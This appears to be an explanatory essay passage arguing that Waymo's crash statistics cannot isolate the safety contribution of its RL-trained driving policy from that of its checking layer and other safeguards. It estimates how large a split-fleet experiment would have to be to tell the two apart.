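Waymo uses RL and its cars crash less often than human drivers, but other safeguards may also contribute to the lower crash rate. The cars have lidar, radar, detailed maps, an onboard layer that checks every plan, and remote assistants. Waymo also runs a separate AI critic that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, so that engineers can correct it. The company also limits where the cars may go, and has excluded freeways since November 2026.

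A total crash rate cannot separate the driving policy's contribution to safety from the checking layer's. Suppose a hazard causes a crash only if the policy makes a dangerous plan and the layer misses it. If the policy makes a dangerous plan in 1 per cent of encounters and the layer misses 10 per cent of those plans, 0.1 per cent of encounters end in a crash. If the policy makes a dangerous plan in 10 per cent of encounters and the layer misses 1 per cent of them, the crash rate is the same, even though the policy makes dangerous plans ten times as often.

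Waymo does not state in these recall reports whether the faulty behaviour came from imitation, RL or hand-written rules. The incidents are therefore evidence against the complete system but not against RL in particular.

Separating the effects would take an experiment in which half of the fleet drives with a policy trained by RL and the other half with the same policy before that training, while the sensors, maps, checks and remote staff stay the same. If the cars without RL had twice as many crashes, the experiment would need about 70 crashes in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the RL half had Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each half would have to drive about 34 million miles, which would take about eight months with the whole fleet driving two million miles a week. For crashes with serious injuries, each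 half would need about two billion miles, or nearly 40 years at the same pace. For a hazard that the fleet has met only two or three times, no practical road experiment would be large enough.
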